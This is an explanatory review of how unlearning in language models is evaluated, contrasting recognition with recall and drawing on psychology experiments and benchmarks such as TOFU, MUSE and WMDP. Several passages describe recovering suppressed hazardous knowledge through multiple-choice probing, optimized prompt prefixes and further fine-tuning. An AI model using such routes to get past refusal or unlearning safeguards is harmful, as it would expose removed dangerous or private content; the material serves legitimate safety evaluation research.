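# Recognition without recall in unlearned language models, and what counts as verified forgetting

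## What unlearning is meant to remove, and how it is usually tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that some chosen content no longer influences it, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers usually test this by asking the model about the content and counting correct answers, which can miss knowledge the model still has. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) trained a language model to refuse certain geography questions, and it refused to name the capital of Canada. But when they asked whether each of several candidate cities was the capital, one at a time, the model usually gave its strongest "Yes" to the correct city. It had lost recall, the ability to produce the content without being shown candidate answers, but kept recognition, the ability to pick the content out from alternatives or accept it as true when shown it.

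People want content removed from models for different reasons. A private person may want a model to stop answering questions about them; *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Language models also pick up sensitive and copyrighted text during pretraining, the initial training on bulk text, and *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) cites the GDPR and the EU AI Act as legal pressure to remove it. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an author who wants the Harry Potter books removed. The author may object to verbatim copying, to the model's knowledge of the story, or to any sign that the books were in the training data.

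Hazardous knowledge differs from other targets of unlearning because nobody in particular owns it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. They favor unlearning over ordinary refusal training because a clever prompt can get around a refusal but can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. This argument holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

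### Three goals under one name

The forget set is the content to remove, and the retain set is the content the model should keep. The original model is the model before unlearning. The natural standard of success is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set (some authors call it the retain model or the oracle). Unlearning exists because retraining a large model on request takes too much compute. For the same reason, experimenters usually build a substitute for the retrained model. They take a pretrained model that was not trained on the content, fine-tune (further train) one copy on the forget and retain sets together, and fine-tune another copy on the retain set alone. Lee and colleagues did this with a version of Llama 2 released before the news articles they wanted it to forget.

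*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three goals that are all called unlearning. Exact unlearning aims for a model equivalent to one retrained without the data to be forgotten. But Maini and colleagues point out that two retrained models that start from different random seeds can give different probabilities to the same text, so there is no single retrained model to match. Approximate unlearning aims for a statistical match, with a bound on how far the unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. The bound resembles those of differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much any one record can affect a result, and it is hard to verify after the fact.

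Heuristic unlearning, the third goal, aims to remove a body of knowledge or a capability rather than the influence of particular training records. Feng and colleagues also include models that simply refuse to produce the material. The forget set is only a sample of what should be removed. Li and colleagues, for example, used biology research papers to represent a whole field of dangerous knowledge, and did not assume that the unlearning method would see the test questions. Nobody has a list of every document from which a model learned virology, so a model retrained without those documents is rarely available for comparison, and developers tend to aim for a low test score instead.

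### How the main methods act on a model

Nearly all practical methods fine-tune the original model on the sum of two objectives, one meant to remove what the model learned from the forget set and one meant to preserve its performance on the retain set. The methods differ mostly in what the first objective acts on.

Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which is high when the model gives a text low probability. Gradient ascent instead raises that loss on the forget set, and the loss has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that the method keeps pushing just as hard on examples the model has already unlearned, so the model keeps drifting from where it started. They call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model loses all general usefulness and outputs gibberish. A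 common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set to slow this down.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It comes from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, and it keeps only the unwanted half, with the forget-set answers in that role. In words, the objective is to make each forget-set answer less probable than it was under the original model, with a pressure that eases as the probability falls:

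$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $D_f$ is the forget set, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the original model, and $r$ is the first probability divided by the second. Each example's gradient-ascent update is multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely, with $\beta$ controlling how quickly. At the common setting $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls to one tenth only when the answer has become about six trillion times less likely. Long answers have tiny probabilities to begin with, so this drop is less extreme than it sounds. The formula has no term for the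 probability that a retrained model would give, so nothing in it stops the training at that point.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. In words, the objective is to drive the hidden states for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction, while those for retain-set text stay where they were:

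$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\,\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\,\lVert M_\theta(x)-M_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's hidden state at that layer, $D_r$ is the retain set, $\mathbf{u}$ is the random vector, $c$ sets its length and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. Li and colleagues first described the method under the name CUT. In that version, they computed the direction by contrasting prompts that call the model a novice with prompts that call it an expert. They found it enough to update the chosen layer and the two before it, which leaves the earliest layers unchanged. The later layers then receive something close to noise when the input contains forbidden material.

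The most direct approach is to train the model to refuse or to give substitute answers. The developer pairs forget-set questions with "I don't know" (Maini and colleagues wrote a hundred versions of it) or with a plausible wrong answer, and trains the model on those pairs in the ordinary way. The model in the Canada example was trained this way. The objective covers only what the model should write in reply to such questions, not how it should respond if someone shows it the answer.

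### What the standard benchmarks measure

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, names TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the standard benchmarks. They test different things.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, all written by GPT-4. A model first learns about all 200 authors and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are invented, Maini and colleagues know exactly where the model got its information about them. One of their scores, ROUGE-L, tests recall by measuring the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. Their main measure of forgetting, the Truth Ratio, is closer to a test of recognition because it uses the probabilities the model assigns to supplied answers. It divides the average probability of five false answers by the probability of a reworded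 true answer, with a correction for length. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's Truth Ratios with those of a retrained model, and the p-value serves as the "forget quality". Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. But a high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and a real difference is easier to miss with the 40 questions about two authors than with the 400 about twenty.

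WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever letter from A to D it scores highest. WMDP therefore tests recognition, and random guessing gets about 25%. Li and colleagues used the unlearning method CUT to lower Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Researchers still use WMDP routinely. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a new unlearning method and judges its removal of hazardous knowledge by accuracy on these questions.

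MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores a model on six measures:

- verbatim memorization: given the opening of a passage, how closely the model's continuation matches the original;
- knowledge memorization: how closely its written answers to questions about the text match the correct ones;
- privacy leakage: whether an outsider can tell from the model's loss that the text was in its training data (a technique called membership inference);
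- utility: how well it still answers questions about the retain set;
- scalability: how it holds up as the forget set grows;
- sustainability: how it holds up under one removal request after another.

Both memorization measures test recall. The privacy measure tests whether the model was trained on a text, which is separate from whether it can answer questions about it.

MUSE also shows why a raw score means little without a comparison. On knowledge memorization, the original models scored 63.9 for the news articles and 59.4 for the books. The retrained models, which had never seen either, still scored 33.1 and 28.9. The score of a model that never learned the content is the test's reference level. Word overlap is one of several sources of this score. In TOFU, the correct answer to one question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that guesses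 "Romance" in the same sentence gets eight of the ten words right. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU before any training on the benchmark's authors.

Scores below the reference level are also suspect. Gradient ascent and NPO, each without a retain term, reduced knowledge memorization in MUSE to 0 on both the news and the books, but the same models also scored 0 on the retain set because they had stopped answering anything. Lee and colleagues count these zero memorization scores as successful removal of the memorized content.

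### The same model can pass one test and fail another

Because some benchmarks test recall and others recognition, "the model passed" can refer to either ability. The reputations of the two best-known methods rest on different tests. In their survey of twelve methods, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, list the original evidence of forgetting for NPO as open questions from TOFU and for RMU as multiple choice from WMDP. (The label is a little rough for NPO, given how the Truth Ratio works.)

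An unlearned model's scores can differ widely between question formats. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied "I don't know" training to Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text. On text questions about the content to be forgotten, its score for free generation fell from 59.5 to 13.7, but its score for classification, where the model chooses an answer instead of writing one, went from 86.3 to 86.4. Its free generation score on the retained content rose from 59.2 to 62.3, so general damage does not explain the drop. Whether the unlearning appears to have worked therefore depends on which test is used.

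Fan and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests often overstate the success of unlearning, because a low score on lettered options doesn't show what the model will write when it answers freely.

### Suppression and erasure

After unlearning, a model may answer wrongly because the content has been suppressed, meaning the model still contains it but does not express it, or because the content has been erased. Suppression might be enough for a company that only wants its chatbot to stop repeating a passage. It is not enough for Li and colleagues' purpose, or for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. It also doesn't give people who asked for deletion what they asked for, and they are poorly placed to find out. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) says standard evaluations measure forget quality, performance on the retain set and resistance to membership inference, and notes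 that none of these directly gives the user verifiable evidence of deletion.

A wrong answer does not show that a fact has been removed, because a model that still encodes the fact can give the same output as one that never learned it. Kaleem demonstrated this with models where he knew in advance which ones encoded the facts. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, drawn from a list of twelve cities, and then ran NPO with the lower layers frozen. Those layers' computations did not change, so the facts were still encoded there. For comparison, he trained models that had never been trained on those facts. He then tried to tell the two kinds of model apart by their answers and scored between 0.52 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Rewording the questions raised the score to 0.58 at most.

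These models had at most 600 million parameters and the facts were one word long, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. The logic still applies to them, because one clear case is enough to show that a model can give wrong answers while its knowledge is intact. Kaleem's score recorded which of the twelve cities the model ranked highest as the next word, so it did not depend on the model writing freely. This is effectively a forced choice, although the prompt was not worded as one, and the suppressed models passed it as well.

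## Recognition and recall as two different abilities

Psychologists studied the gap between recognition and recall long before anyone tried to make a language model forget. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if it is still in storage, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They played recorded lists of 12 to 48 words to 929 students, nearly all teenagers. Each category name came before the words that belonged to it ("weapons", then "bomb"), and the students had to remember only the words. Half the students then wrote down the words they could recall on blank lines, while the other half did so on a sheet that listed the category names. On the 48-word list with one word per category, students recalled about 16 words without the category names and about 35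 with them.

Both groups had learned the list in the same way, so the first group presumably had many more words in memory than it could recall. Some students may have guessed words from the category names, but Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing explained very little. On one 24-word list, the category names added 1.7 correct words per student, where guessing would have added about 0.16. They concluded that nobody can infer what is in a person's memory from what the person retrieves. In unlearning, a suppressed fact is still available but not accessible, while an erased fact is no longer available.

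Tulving and Pearlstone chose to test hinted recall rather than recognition. A recognition test shows the whole word, so a person may pass with less information than they would need to reproduce it. The researchers therefore considered comparisons between recognition and recall "only partly relevant" to their question. Similarly, a model that passes a recognition test has retained something, but it may not have retained the full fact.

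### When recognition is the harder test

Recognition is usually easier than recall. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name that we can't recall but might still recognize among distractors. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, cites two standard explanations: a recognition test has fewer alternatives to choose from, and identifying an item takes less information than reproducing it.

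But Tulving also found that people can fail to recognize words they can recall. Sixteen people learned 48 word pairs, such as "air-port", until they could supply the second word of every pair twice in a row without a mistake. They then looked for those second words in a list that also contained 48 new ones, with no time limit. On average they missed 4.6 of the 48 words, about 10%, although they had just recalled all of them.

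Tulving and Thomson produced a much larger effect in 1973, in an experiment described in *Encoding specificity revisited* (Hannon and Craik, 2001). People studied pairs such as "whisky-WATER". Later they saw a new word, such as "lake", and wrote down six related words, which often included "water". They then circled any words on their own lists that they remembered studying. They recognized only 24% of the studied words they had written, but when they saw the original cue words, such as "whisky", they recalled 63%. Tulving and Thomson proposed that people had stored "water" as something to drink, while "lake" made them think of something to swim in.

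Recognition is therefore not simply a more sensitive version of recall. The two tests supply different cues, and the cue in a recognition test can fail to retrieve the memory. Tulving's rule was that recall cannot exceed recognition when the cues are the same.

### The same gap in a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the prompt. To recall a fact, it has to give the correct answer enough probability to be chosen over all the others, including wrong answers, refusals and changes of subject. In a forced choice, the correct answer only has to be more probable than the listed distractors.

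Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of $p=0.002$ and three distractors a combined probability of $q=0.0004$. Nearly everything else goes to "I don't know". If a tester draws $n=20$ answers at random from the model, the chance that at least one of them is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^n=1-0.998^{20}\approx 0.04.$$

The tester would need about 350 samples for an even chance of seeing the answer once. Among the four options alone, though, the true answer's share of the probability is

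$$\frac{p}{p+q}=\frac{0.002}{0.0024}\approx 0.83.$$

A test that picks the most probable option would mark this model correct every time.

Recall depends on $p$, and recognition depends on the ratio of $p$ to $q$, so unlearning can change one without changing the other. If training on refusals makes all four answers a hundred times less likely, the chance of seeing the true answer in twenty samples drops to 0.04%, but its share among the options stays at 83%. If a method makes only the true answer a hundred times less likely, its share falls to about 5%, far below the 25% expected from a model with no preference. Real methods probably do some of each, which is one reason two unlearned models that never give the answer can score very differently on the same multiple-choice questions.

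Tulving's rule also applies to language models. If an answer is the most probable of all continuations, it is also the most probable on any list that includes it, so a model that can recall a fact will also recognize it as long as the prompt stays the same. But many multiple-choice tests change the prompt by printing the options and asking for a letter. A model may handle that prompt badly and still write the answer when asked directly, which is the case that worries Fan and colleagues.

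### Words that models know but cannot name

Language models show a gap between recognition and recall even without unlearning. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open models 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word. They reworded the definitions so that a model could not simply match a dictionary entry it had read. Each model got 21 attempts per word, one with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) and 20 with random sampling. The models failed all 21 attempts on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones.

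Xia and colleagues then had the models choose between the missing word and three distractors, once with the correct word in each position. They counted a word as recognized if the model chose it at least three times out of four, and as unrecognized if the model chose it at most once. Among the words the models had failed to produce, recognized words outnumbered unrecognized ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. For example, when given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times, but it picked "unilateralism" from the options in all four orders.

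The ratio of 11 to 1 may overstate the models' hidden knowledge, because a model could choose the option that best fits a definition without having stored the link between the word and its definition. To test for this, Xia and colleagues replaced the correct word with a decoy, a wrong word that fitted the definition fairly well. The models chose the decoy in 28–41% of cases, where blind guessing would give 25%. When the correct word was among the options, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy.

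It would be wrong to credit that whole margin to stored knowledge of the word. The correct word fits its definition better than any decoy, so inference from the question helps it more, and Xia and colleagues accordingly treat the margin as an upper limit. They also made the recognition test stricter in several ways, and the ratios shrank each time:

| What counts as recognizing the word | English | Chinese |
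|---|---|---|
| Choosing it over the original distractors | 11.2 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| Choosing it over distractors closer in meaning to the definition | 5.7 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Passing that harder test and also defining the word correctly | 3.9 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| The same, with a failure on either part or an unclear result counted as unrecognized | 1.7 to 1 | 0.65 to 1 |

The last two rows cover only four of the six models, whose ratios on the original test were 10.0 and 4.3 to 1. In Chinese, the strictest count reverses the finding. So the number of words that a model "knows but cannot name" depends heavily on how hard the recognition test is.

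The better evidence comes from a test without answer options. After a model had failed all 21 attempts at a word, it was given the first letter in English, or the first character in Chinese, and sampled 20 more times. Because 20 more samples might produce the word anyway, the test also included a retry without a hint. In English, the plain retry recovered 11.2% of the words, and the retry with the correct first letter recovered 61.6%. In Chinese, the figures were 4.5% and 34.3%. With a wrong first letter, the English rate fell to 4.8%, so the improvement did not come just from receiving a hint.

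This is close to what Tulving and Pearlstone did with category names, and it similarly suggests that the model has information about the word that the definition alone does not bring out. The model may retrieve the word it had failed to produce, or it may search for a word that starts with "u" and fits the definition. Xia and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations. When they gave the first letter of a decoy instead, the models produced the decoy on some items, but in English they produced the true word at least twice as often.

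Giving a model the first letter also recovered some words it had failed to recognize, although less often than words it had recognized, so failing a recognition test does not prove that the content is gone. The hint rarely worked on facts, recovering 2.0% of 300 items that were not about vocabulary, compared with 63% of English words. Most unlearning benchmarks ask about facts, so the first-letter result may have little bearing on them.

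A model's self-report also does little to show whether it can recognize a word. Xia and colleagues gave models the option of responding that a word was on the tip of their tongue, and the models chose it about as often for words they could not recognize as for words they could.

### Models that lose recall when their weights change

The models in *Knowing Without Naming* may never have been able to produce the words they failed on, whereas unlearning starts from a model that can give the answer. Pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to reduce the resources needed to run it, is a closer comparison because the same model can be tested before and after. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the pruning method WANDA to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B. They tested it on 200 questions in each of several languages and tracked the questions that the original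 model could answer both with and without multiple-choice options.

For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model could no longer write the answer but still chose it from four options. Guessing alone can't explain the Swahili and Bengali figures, because it would produce only 25% even if the model had lost every answer. It could account for a larger share of the English figure, which is below 25%.

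Wen and colleagues also measured where the first token of the correct answer ranked among all the pruned model's possible next tokens. The median rank was 3.5 for questions that the model could now answer only as multiple choice, and 17 for questions that the original model had already got wrong. In the first group, the pruned model was often one or two places away from starting the right answer. Drawing ten samples instead of taking the most probable answer recovered 30% of all the pruned model's failures.

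Showing the model candidate answers helped only when the correct one was among them. In a version of the test where the model wrote out its answer, accuracy was 46.9% with no candidates shown, 42.2% after seeing three distractors, and 75.8% after seeing the distractors plus the correct answer. The improvement evidently came from more than seeing what kind of answer was wanted.

Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning usually demotes answers and seldom erases them. That fits the Swahili results well, since ten samples recovered 59% of the failures. It fits Bengali less well. Recognition survived most often in Bengali, but sampling recovered only 12% of the failures, so the model may have lost more of the content and been choosing partly by inference. Harder distractors barely changed the results, but they were chosen for similar spelling and could still have been easy to rule out from the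 question.

Pruning also differs from unlearning in that it damages the whole model a little, while unlearning targets particular content. The pruning results show that changing the weights can remove recall and leave recognition, but they don't show how often unlearning does this.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) adds a measurement of the model's hidden states. It tests 18 open models on 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten cultures. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, had to identify a figure's culture from the states for the figure's name. In the selection test, the model had to choose the right name for a given role and culture from the ten names that fill that role across the cultures. In the generation test, it had to write the name without being given options. Average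 accuracy was 0.79 for the probe, 0.67 for selection and 0.26 for generation. Chance was 0.10 for the probe and for selection.

The probe goes from the name to the culture, while the other two tests go from the culture to the name. A hidden state that identifies a name as Finnish does not have to contain the answer to "Who is the Finnish sky god?", so these results do not have to mean that a single piece of knowledge fades on its way to the output. A name's spelling also reveals a lot about its culture, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.60.

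The drop from 0.67 to 0.26 is a fairer comparison, because the correct answer in both tests is the same name. Phi-4, for example, selected the right name 86% of the time and wrote it 31% of the time. But spelling may help with selection too. Each of the ten options comes from a different culture, so a model that can spot a Finnish-looking name can choose the Finnish god without having learned who holds the role. Selection scores can also be too low. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored only 0.20, but it hardly ever answered with a letter, so its score reflects trouble with the format as well as any lack of knowledge.

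### Three things called recognition

Researchers use "recognition" for at least three abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

In unlearning, recognition most often means identifying which answer is true, as in the Canada example. The source of the fact doesn't matter, so a retrained model may have the same ability because the fact appears elsewhere in its training data.

A second meaning of recognition is identifying that a particular text was in the training data, which researchers test with membership inference. A model trained only on reviews and news stories about Harry Potter can still answer many questions about the books, even though the books were not in its training data.

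Most of the classic psychology experiments test this second kind of recognition. Tulving's subjects all knew the word "port", but some failed to recognize that it had been on the list. Their failures are therefore not direct evidence that a person or a model can recall a fact and then fail to recognize that it is true.

The third meaning is any familiarity with a name or subject. A model may treat the name of one of TOFU's invented authors as familiar and associate it with novels, but retain no information about where the author was born. A private person who has asked for deletion may not want even that much to remain. A multiple-choice question about the birthplace won't detect this familiarity.

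Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, shows how this kind of test can go wrong. Twenty-four students read 96 surnames and circled the ones that belonged to famous people. They then filled in the same surnames from clues, such as a first name and the title of a book. They had failed to recognize only 1.4% of the unusual names they could recall, such as Kierkegaard, but about 35% of the common ones, such as Cooper. One explanation is that "Cooper" on its own brings to mind some other Cooper, whereas "James Fenimore" and *The Last of the Mohicans* lead to the right one. Similarly, if many people share the name of the person who asked for deletion, a model's response to the name alone could provide little evidence of what information it retains about that person.

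### Some hard cases

A model may be able to infer a forgotten fact from retained facts. Suppose the forget set says that a woman was born in Lisbon, while one document in the retain set says that she was born in the same city as her husband and another says that he was born in Lisbon. A model retrained on only the retain set could combine these facts and give the right answer, by recall as well as recognition. If the retrained model is the standard, an unlearned model that does the same has not failed. The woman may disagree, because the chatbot still reveals where she was born. To remove the answer, the developer has to remove some of the retained facts too, which is more work than removing the influence of one document.

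Partial deduction is harder to spot. If the retained text says only that she was born in a Portuguese port, a model can pick Lisbon from a list of Lisbon, Madrid, Vienna and Oslo every time. Without the list, it would have to divide its guesses among Lisbon, Porto, Setúbal and other ports. The result looks like recognition without recall, even though the model has no memory of the deleted fact. Using only Portuguese ports as distractors would remove most of the advantage the list gives. Testing a retrained model on the same questions would show how much of that advantage remained.

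Recall has a similar problem, since a person or a model can produce the right answer by association without remembering it. In *Recallable but not recognizable* (Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021), students studied words and then tried to produce them, either freely or from strongly related cues. Immediately after typing each word, they said whether they had studied it. They judged 22% of the studied words they produced from cues to be new, compared with 7% in free recall. In earlier norms, people who hadn't studied the words produced them from these cues 58% of the time on average, so some of the "recalled" words were probably just the first ones that came to mind. A model that names an author's genre correctly may also be answering by association, which is one more reason to compare its score with the reference level.

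A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to say what B is. Xia and colleagues found related cases in which a model could define a word but could not supply the word from its definition. If an unlearning test asks in the direction the original model never mastered, the unlearned model will seem to have lost recall it never had. Wen and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the questions their model could answer in both formats before they pruned it.

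A model may fail every written-answer and multiple-choice question about a chapter and still continue the chapter word for word when given its first sentence. This resembles Tulving and Thomson's result, with the opening sentence as the cue, as "whisky" was in their experiment. The model recalls the text but fails to recognize facts stated in it. A developer who tested only with questions would therefore miss the copying that the book's author complained about.

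## How recognition is tested, and when it amounts to a leak

Every recognition test gives the model part of the answer. The common formats differ in how much they give, and testers can score each one in more than one way. Two careful teams could therefore test the same unlearned model and disagree about how much it still knows.

### Four formats and what each gives the model

A four-option test such as WMDP shows the model the correct answer alongside three wrong ones, so the model can work by elimination. The test also offers no option to decline. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that two ordinary chat models almost never refused WMDP questions in this format, and that they were about as accurate on questions they refused in open-ended form as on those they didn't. The format is therefore useful for finding suppressed knowledge,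 but it shows little about what a user would see.

In yes/no verification, which Proud and Fram used in the Canada example, the model sees one candidate at a time. They scored each candidate $c$ for question $q$ by its log-odds:

$$\log p(\text{Yes}\mid q,c)-\log p(\text{No}\mid q,c)$$

The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. If the model tends to answer "Yes" whatever the city, this tendency adds roughly the same amount to every score, so the ranking stays the same. A tester who only counted "Yes" answers would conclude that the model recognizes everything. The model doesn't have to produce the candidate itself, but it gets no alternatives to compare it with. The tester has to supply the candidates, and Proud and Fram had a smaller model propose them.

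The third format ranks candidates by the likelihood of their full text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on data without hazardous biology, uses it as an alternative to multiple choice. The tester runs the model once for each option and measures how probable that option is as a continuation of the question:

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a\mid q)$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$. Without this division, short answers would tend to score higher because fewer probabilities are multiplied together. The correction is imperfect because a long name gets too high an average if its ending is predictable from its beginning. This test gives the model the exact wording of the answer but doesn't show it the options side by side. Of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, 197 don't work in this format because they make no sense without their options, for example when one option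 is "Both A and C".

In a fill-in question, the model has to write the missing word or phrase itself, so the test is closer to recall. But the surrounding sentence usually reveals what kind of answer is wanted, and if it is copied from the forget set, it may also trigger verbatim memory.

Question format affects how much forgetting a tester finds. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) compares several formats on unlearned models, including assertion–reason questions, which ask whether each of two statements is true and whether the second explains the first. The models made more errors on these and on true/false questions than on multiple-choice and fill-in questions. The paper treats the higher error rates as evidence of stronger forgetting. That is doubtful for the assertion–reason questions, because the models often judged both statements correctly and failed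 only on the link between them.

### Scoring by letter, by text and by what the model writes

A tester can score the same four-option question by the letter or by the option text to which the model assigns the highest probability. Feng and colleagues compared the two rules on WMDP biology questions after giving unlearned models some further training. The models regained roughly the original model's accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, and the shortfall was clearest for models unlearned with NPO.

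Feng and colleagues found a similar gap when they put a specially optimized string of text before each question. An unlearned model scored 53.9% when it answered by letter and 26.3% when they graded the answers it wrote. The 26.3% may still reflect some knowledge, because a model that writes freely will rarely hit the right answer by luck. The 25% chance rate applies only when the model picks from four options.

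The scoring rule can even change which unlearning method looks better. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues looked for the shortest added text that would make a model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was short enough. When the correct letter only had to rank above the other three letters, RMU and NPO both reduced the success rate slightly. When it had to rank above every other token, both reduced it a lot. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU reduced the success rate on the biology and cybersecurity questions, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

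Letter scores can also be too low. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU when graded by its next-token letter, but 50.8% when graded by the choice stated in its written response. For a version of Mistral-7B, the two figures were almost equal. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that next-token scores depend more on prompt wording and option position than scores from written responses do, and warns against relying on next-token scores where refusals are likely. Refusals are likely for most questions about forgotten or hazardous content.

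Scores also depend on whether the prompt shows the answer options. In *Deep Ignorance*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the WMDP biology questions as ordinary multiple choice and 46.3% when the researchers left the options out of the prompt and ranked them by text likelihood. The second test excluded questions unsuitable for that format, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but other models had similar drops.

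Another complication is that an unlearned model may not answer with a letter at all. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, counted an answer as well formed only if the next token was A, B, C or D. After RMU, 40% of Zephyr-7B's answers to the biology questions were well formed, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues gave the malformed answers the score for guessing, 25%, so the total came to about

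$$0.4\times 40\%+0.6\times 25\%=31\%.$$

They also tested ELM, which trains a model to write as a novice in the subject would. The ELM model's answers were well formed 90% of the time, and it too scored about 30%. The two models behaved very differently despite their similar totals. The RMU model's 40% suggests that it retained some knowledge, although it may have followed the format mainly on questions that unlearning had affected least. For most of the methods they tested, scores based on the probabilities of the answer letters closely tracked scores based on the actual output. Jang and colleagues took this as evidence that bad formatting was not masking knowledge the models still had.

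A careless scoring rule can overstate a model's knowledge. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, examined a lenient rule that accepts any answer containing the correct letter. They tested it on a model that handles images and text, without showing the model the answer options, as some testers do. The model scored 87%, but it still scored 84% when they marked the same answers against a deliberately wrong letter, so the rule barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even with the options shown, one NPO model scored 90% under the lenient rule but 67% by letter probabilities, because its answers listed several letters.

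### Options that give the answer away

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. *Deep Ignorance* showed three large models only the answer options from the WMDP biology test, and the models scored 50–55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 if each had guessed at random.

Some of the clues are crude. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option was correct in 42% of these questions, and that options such as "All of the above" were correct most of the time. The small model Gemma-2B-it tended to choose such options wherever they appeared. It answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, and it still got 39 of those right in every order when the question was removed.

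Testers can check, without running a model, whether crude clues give away the right answers. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, uses five rules: choose the longest option, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question, the one least like the others, or the one most like them. If any rule scores well above chance, the test needs new wrong options.

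*BenchMarker* (2026) distinguishes using clues like these from inferring the question from the options. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also infer that the question was about recycling, since the other three don't break down, and answer that question. The paper treats the second route as less of a problem because the model answers the intended question.

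For unlearning, the second route may even require the knowledge under test. If the options are four statements about a virus and only one is true, a model that knows virology can pick it without the question. The scores of the models trained for *Deep Ignorance* suggest that this happened:

| Training data | All questions | The 405 answered from the options alone | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
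| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Hazardous biology removed, weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Hazardous biology removed, strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Filtering lowered the score by 17–24 points on the 405 questions and by about 9 on the rest. The unfiltered model started with a higher score on the 405, so it had more room to drop, but removing biology from the training data should have changed little if those questions had required no biology. Discarding all 405 therefore removes some good questions along with the bad ones.

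The filtered models also stayed well above 25%, even on the 868 questions. The filter may have missed some documents, and knowledge of general biology may be enough to rule out some options. Either way, 25% would be the wrong target for an unlearned model on this test.

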